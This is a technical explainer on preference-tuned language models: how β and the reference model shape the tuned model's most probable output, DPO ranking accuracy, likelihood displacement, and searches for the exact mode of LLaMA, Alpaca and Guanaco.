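This always holds if y⁺ is already the reference model's most probable output, because the right-hand side is then never positive. In that case, tuning only increases y⁺'s probability relative to the other outputs.

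It also holds if the reference model gives all the candidates the same probability, since the reward alone then decides their order. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that if the reward model mistakenly scores a worse output higher in that case, the ideal tuned model makes the worse output more probable, with nothing to counteract the error.

For any fixed lead in reward and any fixed disadvantage under the reference model, a low enough β makes the higher-reward output more probable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the reward term of the objective, which concentrates probability on few outcomes, while the KL term only limits that concentration.

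A low β doesn't help when several responses share the top reward, as often happens in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where every correct solution gets the same score. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ideal tuned model keeps the reference model's odds between two equally rewarded responses, whatever β is. If the reference model writes one correct solution 50 times as often as another, so does the ideal tuned model.

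### The odds between two responses

Rewards are hard to interpret on their own, but the formula also works with raters' votes. Let α be the share of raters who prefer y_w to y_l. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds α/(1 − α) equal e raised to the reward gap. Chen and colleagues substitute this into the ratio of two optimal probabilities, in which Z(x) cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

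Suppose 75% of raters prefer response B to response A, which is odds of 3 to 1, but the reference model makes A 100 times as probable as B. At β = 1, tuning multiplies B's odds against A by 3, which leaves A about 33 times as probable as B. At β = 0.1, tuning multiplies those odds by 3^10, or 59,049, which makes B about 590 times as probable as A. B becomes the more probable response when 3^(1/β) exceeds 100, which happens when β is below about 0.24.

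The same votes and reference model can thus produce either order, depending on a number that developers usually pick by trial and error. Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 10 for two of their models. Neither outcome in the example matches the raters' 3 to 1 split. A later section covers how well samples reflect disagreement.

The formula assumes that α is the true share of all raters who would prefer the response. Most datasets have only one vote per pair, so the observed share is 100%, and the formula then makes the best odds infinite. A DPO model trained on such a pair can therefore keep lowering its loss on that pair by raising the odds further. The formula describes what the model should learn from accurate shares, not where training on single votes would lead if it continued indefinitely.

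The reference model's odds between two responses can also be far more lopsided than 100 to 1, especially when the responses differ in length. In a conversation about VPN services from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the rater preferred a long paragraph of advice to the reply "You're welcome." Chen and colleagues' reference model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, gave the short reply a log-probability 457.6 nats higher.

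At β = 0.1, the long reply would need a reward lead of 45.8 to become the more probable one, which means raters would have to prefer it by nearly 10^20 to 1. At β = 0.01, a lead of 4.6 would be enough, or a preference of about 99%. Chen and colleagues chose this pair as an example of data that is hard to learn, so it is an extreme case, but the cause is general. Length lowers a response's probability under the reference model, so a long response becomes the mode only if its reward is high enough to make up the difference.

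### One good answer with many wordings

When a good answer's probability is split among many wordings, it also needs a larger reward for one of those wordings to become the mode. Suppose a model can phrase a good answer in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.0008, and has one fixed refusal with a probability of 0.05. The remaining 15% is spread over responses that are each less probable than the refusal. Sampling returns the good answer 80% of the time, but the refusal is the mode because it is 62.5 times as probable as any single phrasing of the good answer.

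If these are the reference model's probabilities, tuning can make an answer the most probable output. If raters like all 1,000 phrasings equally, tuning multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, and a phrasing overtakes the refusal once its reward lead exceeds β log 62.5. At β = 0.1, the required lead is 0.41, so 60% of raters need to prefer the answer to the refusal. At β = 1, the required lead is 4.1, so 98% need to prefer it.

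The required lead grows with the number of phrasings. If a million phrasings share the same 80%, the required lead at β = 0.1 is 1.1, which corresponds to a preference of 75%. Each further thousandfold increase in the number of phrasings adds 0.69 to the required lead.

The mode also improves later than the samples do. When each of the 1,000 phrasings has become exactly as probable as the refusal, together they are 1,000 times as probable. A user who samples from the model will then almost never see the refusal, although it is still tied for the mode.

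In practice, raters and reward models don't score all wordings equally, and a small β magnifies the differences. A reward gap of 0.5 between two phrasings means that 62% of raters prefer the higher-scoring one. If both have the same reference probability, the ideal tuned model at β = 0.1 makes the preferred phrasing 148 times as probable as the other. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low β and say that such a setting leaves effectively one solution. At that value, a reward gap of 0.01, far too small for raters to notice, multiplies the relative probability of the higher-scoring phrasing by about 22,000.

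This concentration helps the mode match what raters preferred, because a favoured phrasing can become more probable than a fixed refusal much sooner than the calculation with equal rewards suggests. But it also reduces diversity, and the phrasing may be favoured because of a quirk of the reward model.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose avoiding that loss by changing the rewards. Their method picks a good response that already has high probability under the reference model, then raises the rewards of other good responses until all of them are equally probable at the optimum. This makes samples more varied. It doesn't by itself make the mode worse, because the odds between the chosen response and a bad one depend only on those two responses.

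### Rare bad strings that training never samples

The same arithmetic applies to the rare noise that Yoshida and colleagues blamed for bad modes in translation. Suppose a reference model gives some bad string, such as an empty response, a probability of 10^-12, and gives each of a vast number of good responses a probability of e^-100. A 100-token response has that probability if each token has a probability of e^-1.

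The bad string's log-probability is ln(10^-12) = −27.6, about 72 nats higher than that of each good response. For a good response to become more probable than the bad string at β = 0.1, its reward has to be 7.2 higher. That means raters prefer it by about 1,400 to 1, which is plausible if the alternative is a blank reply. At β = 1 the reward gap would have to be 72, or odds of about 10^31 to 1, which no practical number of comparisons could establish.

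If β is small and the reward is accurate, the ideal tuned model's most probable output is good. Training may never produce that model, because a model that writes the bad string once in a trillion samples would have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of writing it in ten million attempts at this prompt. Reinforcement learning would almost certainly never sample the string and penalize it, just as raters would never see it.

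The objective also barely penalizes a model for failing to correct the string. Suppose a tuned model otherwise matches π* but leaves the bad string at 10^-12. If all the good responses have the same reward, the string is still the mode. Yet because the objective weights each response by how often the model writes it, the model falls short of the best possible score by only about 7 × 10^-12 points of reward, which is too small for any practical measure of training success to detect.

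Tuning could keep a bad string from being the most probable response in two ways, even if the model never samples that string during training. First, a neural network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so training on the ones it does sample may also lower the probability of the bad string (or raise it). Second, tuning may concentrate probability on fewer good responses. At most a trillion responses can have a probability of 10^-12 or more, so a model that spreads its answers over a few thousand wordings will give some of them a higher probability than the bad string, even if training never penalizes it.

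This argument rests on the training objective, and nobody appears to have tested it directly. A test could plant a rare string in a reference model's training data, then tune the model on preferences that never mention the string. It would compare the string's probability with that of the most probable good response, before and after tuning.

The nearest evidence comes from several studies, cited by Chen and colleagues, in which DPO lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Because probabilities add up to 1, the lost probability must have gone to responses outside the preference data, which no rater has checked and some of which may be undesirable. These studies don't establish that this shift makes a rare bad response the most probable output.

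Even at its optimum, the objective leaves some probability on every response the reference model can write, including bad ones. If all rewards lie between −B and B, tuning can change a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(2B/β), according to *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026).

### Learning the top-reward response from less data

If the mode is unreliable, an alternative is to return the response with the highest reward. Kang argues that this response is also much easier to learn than the tuned distribution.

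His measure is called temperature-zero regret. For a prompt x, let y⁺ be the response with the highest true reward, and ŷ the response that a fitted reward model ranks highest. The regret is the true reward lost by returning ŷ, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[r(x, y^+) - r(x, \hat{y})\big].$$

Kang proves that the number of comparisons needed to bring this regret below ε grows like log(1/ε). In earlier guarantees for recovering the whole tuned distribution, the number grows like 1/ε, where ε is instead the shortfall in the KL-penalized objective. Ignoring constants, cutting the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes twice as many comparisons for the top-ranked response and 100 times as many for the distribution.

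The difference arises because identifying the best response takes less precision than estimating the full tuned distribution. If the best response leads the runner-up by a clear margin, the fitted rewards still rank it first as long as each is off by less than half that margin. The chance of a larger error falls exponentially as the number of comparisons grows. The tuned distribution, however, changes with even a small correction to any reward.

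The result assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model (or its extension to more than two options), with a true reward that the reward model can represent. It also assumes that the candidate reward functions are continuous and form a compact set, and that training finds the exact best fit. The most restrictive assumption is that, under every reward function in that set, each prompt's best response scores higher than all the others by at least some fixed margin.

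That last condition is doubtful for whole texts. Two versions of a good answer that differ by one comma will have almost the same reward, so the margin is close to zero and the guarantee becomes weak or empty. Kang defends the condition by arguing that people can't reliably tell apart responses with tiny reward differences. This is a good reason not to care which version comes first, but the theorem as stated still requires a single winner.

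Kang also ran a simulation with six possible responses and prompts represented by five numbers each. He chose a problem in which the best response always led by at least 0.27. With up to 1,000 comparisons and 200 repetitions, an exponential curve fitted the fall in regret better than a curve proportional to 1/n, with an R² of 0.88 against 0.66 on a log scale. He notes that the simulation does not meet all the theorem's conditions, because the set of possible rewards includes one that ties all six responses.

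Kang's temperature-zero regret concerns the response ranked highest by the reward alone, not the output of a tuned model decoded at temperature 0. Greedy decoding follows the tuned model's probabilities, which combine the reward with the reference model. In his simulation, the reference model gives all six responses the same probability, so the top-ranked response is also the tuned model's most probable one. In a language model, the two would usually differ. His result therefore supports choosing outputs with a reward model, but gives no assurance about the tuned model's most probable output. It also leaves open how to find the top-ranked response, which is easy among six candidates but impossible among all the strings a language model can write.

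### Average reward and probability under the untuned model

*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula for π* to derive a trade-off between reward and probability under the reference model. The result seems to imply that more probable text from a tuned model is lower in quality, but it does not concern the tuned model's own probabilities.

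Taking the logarithm of the formula gives

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

As with the coin tosses, the average of log π* over a large collection of responses from the tuned model will almost certainly be close to a fixed value, set by the model's entropy. The averages of log π_ref and r/β must then add up to a nearly constant total. If one collection has a higher average reward than another, its average log-probability under the reference model must be lower by a matching amount.

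For example, suppose log π_ref and r/β add up to −100. They might average −150 and 50 in one collection, and −130 and 30 in another. The second collection is more probable under the reference model and has the lower reward, but both are equally probable under the tuned model.

Tan and colleagues compared reward with log-probability under the untuned model, using responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model tuned for helpfulness with RLHF. They sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts under each of 25 settings, which varied the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 and the rule for discarding improbable tokens. They then resampled each of the 25 sets of responses to form 2,000 collections per set. Average reward and average log-probability had a correlation of −0.93 across the collections, but the rank correlation across single responses was 0.38.

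This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship between individual items flips between group averages. On single responses, the reward model and the untuned model tend to agree, probably because the untuned model has learned from plenty of helpful text. Comparing collections of responses removes that agreement because the two averages have a nearly fixed total, so one must fall when the other rises.

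The correlation of −0.93 is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 50,000 collections were resampled from 25 sets of responses. It mostly reflects differences between 25 sampling settings. The theory also applies to collections drawn from one fixed distribution, but changing the temperature changes the distribution and therefore the constant total. Tan and colleagues do find that higher temperatures gave less probable text with higher average reward, but typicality alone doesn't predict that.

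They report an even stronger correlation of −0.97 for a DPO model based on Mistral 7B. For this model, they had no separate reward model and computed the reward from the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the untuned model's. A response to which the untuned model assigns a low probability then tends to get a high reward by construction, so the correlation adds little independent support.

The trade-off exists only because the tuned model's average log-probability stays fixed while its two components, the reward and the reference log-probability, vary. Searching for the mode leaves that typical region and raises log π* as far as possible, which can increase the reward, the reference probability or both. So even if the trade-off is as strong as reported, responses with a high probability under the tuned model don't necessarily have low rewards.

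For responses to a single prompt, the formula suggests that log-probability and reward are positively related. The covariance of log π* with the reward equals the covariance of log π_ref with the reward, plus the variance of the reward divided by β. The second term is never negative, and the first is probably positive too if the 0.38 for single responses also holds within prompts. An ideally tuned model should then tend to give its better samples higher probabilities. But a correlation among samples gives no information about a refusal or an empty string that is more probable than any of them but is rarely sampled.

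## Whether tuned models rate preferred responses as more probable

With perfect training and a low enough β, a tuned model would give nearly every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Real models fall far short of this. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order, for 14 open models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Four of them were preference-tuned: Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Tulu 2 DPO 7B and Zephyr 7B DPO.

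### Ranking accuracy on six datasets

The datasets differ in who wrote the responses and who judged them. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose between replies from Anthropic's models. Stanford Human Preferences and StackExchange Preferences use readers' votes on text people posted online. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged responses from four language models. AlpacaFarm's validation set has several human votes on each pair. Synthetic Instruct contains machine-generated responses.

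The table shows Zephyr's scores before and after DPO. The raw score compares the probabilities of whole responses. The per-token score compares the geometric means of their token probabilities, which removes the automatic penalty for length.

| Dataset | Chance | Raw, before DPO | Raw, after DPO | Per token, before DPO | Per token, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 50% | 46.2% | 46.5% | 49.5% | 50.9% |
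| Stanford Human Preferences | 50% | 23.5% | 23.4% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| AlpacaFarm | 50% | 41.5% | 42.1% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Synthetic Instruct | 50% | 78.9% | 79.6% | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| UltraFeedback (order of four responses) | 4.2% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| StackExchange (order of all answers) | varies | 22.3% | 22.3% | 32.2% | 33.0% |

DPO changed no score by more than 1.4 points. Tuning explains little of the high scores on Synthetic Instruct, since even GPT-2, a small untuned model from 2019, got 81.5% per token. The UltraFeedback result is more surprising, because the Zephyr models' DPO stage used that dataset. Putting four responses in exactly the right order is harder than ranking a pair, but Zephyr still did worse than random guessing.

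On AlpacaFarm, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 40% raw and 53% per token, about the same as Zephyr. Chen and colleagues used the pairwise odds formula and the raters' votes to calculate the scores that perfect training would have given. Across five values of β from 0.01 to 10, the median calculated score for these two models was 99% raw and 97% or 98% per token.

The raw figures for perfect training look too high. The calculation treats a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1, which at β = 10 only doubles the odds of the preferred response over the other. Whole responses often differ in probability by far more than a factor of two, so doubling the odds could hardly raise the share of pairs ranked correctly from 41.5%, the figure for Zephyr's reference model, to 90%, the lowest raw figure given for Zephyr at any β. At β = 0.01, the same vote could overcome a difference of about 690 nats, so a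 large gap between real and perfect training is still plausible there.

### Why raw scores fall below chance

Raters tend to choose the longer response, which usually has the lower raw probability. A rule that always picked the shorter response would therefore match raters' choices less than half the time, and ranking by raw probability works much like that rule. All 14 models scored between 39.1% and 42.1% on AlpacaFarm, and between 23.1% and 24.8% on the Stanford test set. GPT-2 and Zephyr would be unlikely to score so similarly if the content of the responses determined the ranking.

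Preferred responses are sometimes only slightly longer than rejected ones. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, the average difference is about 2.9 words, and length alone can't separate the two.

Per-token scores on AlpacaFarm are at or slightly above chance, between 49.8% and 55.6%. These scores don't show what a model is likely to write, because they use length-normalized probabilities and the most probable output depends on the raw ones. Chen and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to sample from length-normalized probabilities.

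### Why DPO rarely reverses an order

DPO starts from the reference model's order, which is often wrong. Suppose that the reference model favours the rejected response, with a log-probability c nats higher than that of the preferred one. Chen and colleagues prove that the tuned model ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair has fallen to

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. At β = 0.1, the required loss depends on the reference model's error as follows:

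| Reference model's odds for the rejected response | c | Loss needed for the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| About 500 million to 1 | 20 | 0.13 |
| About 5 × 10^21 to 1 | 50 | 0.007 |
| The earlier "You're welcome" example | 457.6 | About 10^-20 |

An error of 50 nats is not extreme for whole responses, which may contain hundreds of tokens. The training gradient on a pair also shrinks as the pair's loss falls. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives a gradient proportional to σ(−m), where m is the difference in implicit reward between the two responses. This factor starts at 0.5. By the time the model rates the two responses in a pair with c = 50 as equally probable, it has dropped to 0.007, about one seventy-fifth of its starting value.

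Chen and colleagues tested how often the order changes in practice by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each. In one Pythia run, when the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly. Until then, it had mostly widened the gap in pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

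Some methods related to DPO have the same weakness. Identity preference optimization (IPO) trains for a fixed increase in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. If the reference model rates the rejected response as more probable by a margin larger than that increase, the rejected response remains more probable even after a perfect fit.

### When the preferred response becomes less probable

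DPO often makes the preferred response less probable. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it falls even when both become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops further. If both responses start at a log-probability of −100, and training moves the preferred one to −110 and the rejected one to −130, the loss falls even though the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less probable than before.

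One explanation comes from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*. They average the implicit reward over responses sampled from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

The average log-ratio is zero before training and negative after any change to the model. Preferred responses can still gain probability. If the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and tuning moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, the log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61. Their average is negative even though the first response became more probable.

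Developers often prepare the reference model by training it to imitate the preferred responses. If that works perfectly, the preferred responses are typical samples from the reference model, so their average log-probability has to fall during DPO. Experiments on summarizing Reddit posts fit this account. When Rafailov and colleagues trained the model on preferred responses first, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses declined. When they skipped that step, the preferred responses' implicit rewards stayed above zero.

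But imitation training can't be the only cause, because Razin, Malladi and colleagues found the same fall in models that had skipped it (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024). They call the fall likelihood displacement. In their simplest experiment, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, and each answer was one token long. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

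| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, and forms of "yes" |

Razin and colleagues call the first fall in probability benign because "yes" means the same thing with or without a capital letter. In the other two, some of the probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning, which they call catastrophic displacement.

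They explain this with the model's token vectors. A token's score depends on how well its vector matches the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The two words have similar meanings, so the subtraction cancels much of what they share, and moving in the remaining direction can make "Yes" more probable.

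For longer responses, they measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S⁺ and S⁻ be the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The score is then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2.$$

To test it, Razin and colleagues picked sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of the score and trained a separate model on each. The preferred responses' probability fell more after training on pairs with higher scores, and rose after training on pairs with low scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, didn't predict the falls.

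Preference training also made models refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per unsafe prompt from each chat model, labelled refusals as preferred, and trained the model on these pairs. Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so training often made one refusal less probable in favour of another, and some of the probability shifted to compliant responses. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores fixed the problem.

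Displacement may be especially harmful in mathematics, because a problem has few other correct answers to which the preferred response's lost probability could shift. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning. But DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is frequently benign there.

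Preferred responses that lose probability early in training don't usually regain it with more training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. The figure was 4.21% with a modified loss that strengthens the pull towards the reference model when a preferred response loses probability.

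Another remedy is to add a loss term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that this largely suppresses the fall. Such a term also kept refusal rates from dropping in Razin and colleagues' experiment, although filtering the pairs raised them more.

### Where the lost probability goes

Much of the probability that DPO takes from other responses can go to outputs that were already the most probable, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), DPO can lower the probability of every response except the one the model is most confident in.

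A single step of text generation shows how this happens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and training pushes down the third because it continues a rejected response. The gradient raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their probabilities. After one gradient step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The first token has gained probability and the second has lost it, although raters neither chose the first nor rejected the second.

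The preferred response offsets the downward push on rejected tokens only while the two responses share the same preceding text. After they diverge, the rejected tokens follow text that doesn't occur in the preferred response. The network's shared parameters can then spread the push to other texts, including the preferred response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that when Pythia 410M, a small model, was trained on HH-RLHF, both the preferred and rejected responses lost probability while probability concentrated on the model's high-confidence outputs.

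If squeezing is the main effect, DPO makes the reference model's most probable response even more probable, whether or not it is good. That response could be a sound answer or a stock phrase. Razin and colleagues' experiments suggest that the direction of the update also matters, and they caution that it is generally hard to say which kinds of long responses become more probable.

### Raw probability and implicit reward

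A DPO model can rank pairs of responses much less accurately by their probabilities alone than by its implicit reward, which compares each response's probability with its probability under the reference model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 DPO models both ways on pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Without the reference model, average accuracy fell by 4.5 to 18 points. The last four columns below give the change in each category.

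| Model | Implicit reward | Raw probability | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2% | 64.2% | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8% | 62.9% | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 75.4% | 64.5% | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 71.3% | 66.8% | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

Raw probability beat chance here, unlike in most of Chen and colleagues' tests, probably because Lambert and colleagues chose preferred responses that were no longer than the rejected ones. Many of the reasoning pairs are code snippets that differ by only a token or two, which may be why the reference model made little difference for those pairs.

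Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) balanced length differently in *RM-Bench*. They wrote each correct and incorrect response in three styles, from concise to long and formatted, and compared every correct version with every incorrect one, so a bias towards short responses would help as often as it hurt. They tested four 13-billion-parameter DPO models, each trained on a different dataset. Raw probability scored between 44.6% and 54.4%, around chance, while the implicit reward scored between 57.5% and 62.1%. The implicit reward also did better than separate reward models trained on the same four datasets, which scored between 52.2% and 60.1%.

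So DPO models learn something about preferences that doesn't show in their raw probabilities. The reference model's probabilities reflect length, common phrasing and much else besides quality, and dividing the tuned model's probabilities by them removes most of these effects. The division has to use the right reference model. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar but wrong one, accuracy fell to around chance.

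The implicit reward also has limits. On older test sets, which consist largely of human preferences, Tulu 2's DPO models averaged between 47.7% and 52.8%, while leading separate reward models scored above 70%. The response with the highest implicit reward can still be one that the model almost never produces.

### From ranking pairs to the most probable output

Poor ranking accuracy doesn't show that a model's most probable output is poor. The tuned models wrote few, if any, of the responses in Chen and colleagues' datasets. If a model gives one Reddit comment a probability of 10^-100 and a better one 10^-120, it has ranked them wrongly, but it will write neither. GPT-2 is a clearer example, since its raw score on AlpacaFarm is within two points of Zephyr's although it can't reliably follow instructions. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

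The scores suggest that tuning leaves the penalty for length largely in place, which could make the most probable output very short, as in translation. But the pairs contain ordinary responses, so they don't show whether this happens. A more direct test would have people rate several of the tuned model's own responses to each prompt and check whether the more probable ones get higher ratings.

Ranking accuracy can still track the quality of a model's output early in training. Chen and colleagues followed Pythia 2.8B through one pass of DPO on HH-RLHF and measured its win rate by having GPT-4 compare 500 of its responses with the reference model's. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's parameters moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving.

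They then varied how much weight the loss gives to the reference model. When that weight was at least 1.25 times its normal value, the two measures moved in the same direction. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the pairs too far apart damages writing ability that the model gained before tuning. The evidence comes from one model and one dataset, but *AMaPO* (2025) later adopted the idea. It uses ranking accuracy as its main measure of training, and treats it as a predictor of performance only within a certain distance of the reference model.

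### Training on a model's own responses

If a model ranks pairs poorly because they are unlike anything it writes, training it on its own responses (on-policy training) might help. Research on this method in 2025 and 2026 has mostly reported output quality rather than repeating the ranking test on newer models.

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's own responses with UltraFeedback's fixed ones, using the same reward model to label both. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after one round of DPO.

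| Model | Before DPO | Fixed responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

At first, training on a model's own responses worked better than training on fixed responses only for Llama 3, which started as the strongest of the three models. After Zephyr had a first round on fixed responses, a second round on its own responses raised its win rate to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% after a second fixed round. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples, and benefits from its own responses once it can produce high-quality ones.

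These win rates don't measure whether a model gives its better responses higher probabilities. On-policy training also doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues observed it with refusals that the models had generated themselves. Preferred responses lose the most probability when the paired responses are alike, and a model's samples for one prompt often are.

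## Searching for the mode of tuned models

The most direct way to judge a model's most probable output is to find it. Yoshida and colleagues found it for three versions of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. Their translation and story models have less than a twentieth as many parameters.

### Exact modes of three LLaMA models

The search was the same depth-first search as before, with a change to save memory. A transformer stores vectors for every token it has processed, and the search may go hundreds of tokens deep, so keeping a full set at every depth would take memory proportional to the square of the depth. The modified search keeps only the newest token's vectors at each depth and rebuilds the full set if it returns to try another branch.

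One of the three models was the original, untuned LLaMA. The other two, Alpaca and Guanaco, are LLaMA models that other developers tuned to follow instructions. Yoshida and colleagues searched for each model's mode on 1,000 instructions from a public dataset, databricks-dolly-15k.

| Model | Prompts with an empty mode | Typical probability of an empty response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
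| Alpaca | 16% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

These percentages understate the share of useless modes. For another 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output", probably left over from its training data. Guanaco's mode was often part of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. All of these outputs have very few variants, as expected from the noise argument.

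LLaMA's mode was most often empty for open-ended prompts. When it was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. As in translation, empty modes were also more common when the expected output was long, even though the probability of an empty response stayed level or fell as expected length increased.

Alpaca and Guanaco were tuned on demonstrations, which are example responses for the model to imitate, and not on preferences. This matters for empty modes because every demonstration contains a full answer, and so trains the model not to stop at the first token. Preference pairs rarely do this directly, because they hardly ever include an empty response. But developers usually train a model on demonstrations before tuning it on preferences, so most preference-tuned models will already have had this training.

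Exact searches for the mode of models trained with RLHF or DPO are hard to find. The experiments below that test such models use beam search, so they can show whether more probable outputs are better, but not what the mode is.

### Adding a quality classifier to the search

Yoshida and colleagues also tested whether LLaMA-7B has outputs that are both probable and good. They looked for the most probable response among those with some attribute a, here "good quality". By Bayes' rule, the score of a partial response y₁…y_t becomes, up to a constant,

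$$\log p(y_1 \dots y_t \mid x) + \log p(a \mid x, y_1 \dots y_t).$$

A small classifier estimates the second term, the log probability that the finished response will be good. To train it, the team had LLaMA respond to 14,000 instructions and labelled a response good if it was not empty and a public reward model scored it above a threshold. Only 17.6% of the responses met both conditions.

They then compared ordinary beam search with the classifier-guided version on 248 short instructions, using a beam of 5 for both.

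| Judge | Preferred the guided output | Tie | Preferred the ordinary output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human raters | 55.0% | 14.6% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4 | 56.9% | 16.9% | 26.2% |
| The reward model | 64.9% | 17.0% | 18.1% |

The human ratings are the strongest evidence here because the reward model also supplied the classifier's labels. Avoiding empty outputs explains only part of the gain. On prompts where ordinary beam search returned some text, the guided output still had a higher reward 59.9% of the time and a lower reward 19% of the time.

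This score closely resembles log π_ref + r/β, which the mode of the ideal preference-tuned model maximizes. Both add a measure of quality to the untuned model's log-probability. The experiment is therefore some evidence that a well-tuned model's mode could be much better than the untuned model's. It doesn't show that searching beats sampling, because both methods in the comparison were beam searches.

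### Likelihood search as reward search

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that searching an ideal DPO model for probable text is the same as searching for text whose reward is high after subtracting the penalty for leaving the reference model. For complete responses, this follows from the formula for the ideal tuned model. They extend the result to partial responses, which beam search has to compare.

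Let s_t be the prompt and the tokens written so far, and a_t the next token. Let V(s) be the value of the text s, meaning how promising it is as a beginning. It equals β times the log of the average of e^(future reward/β) over the reference model's continuations, and it is zero once the response is complete. In the ideal tuned model, each token satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

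A token gains probability if it earns a reward itself or leads to text with better prospects. When these equations are added up over several tokens, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping sum. Moving the reference model's term to the other side leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K} \big[ r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) \big] + V(s_{K+1}) = V(s_0) + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{K} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t).$$

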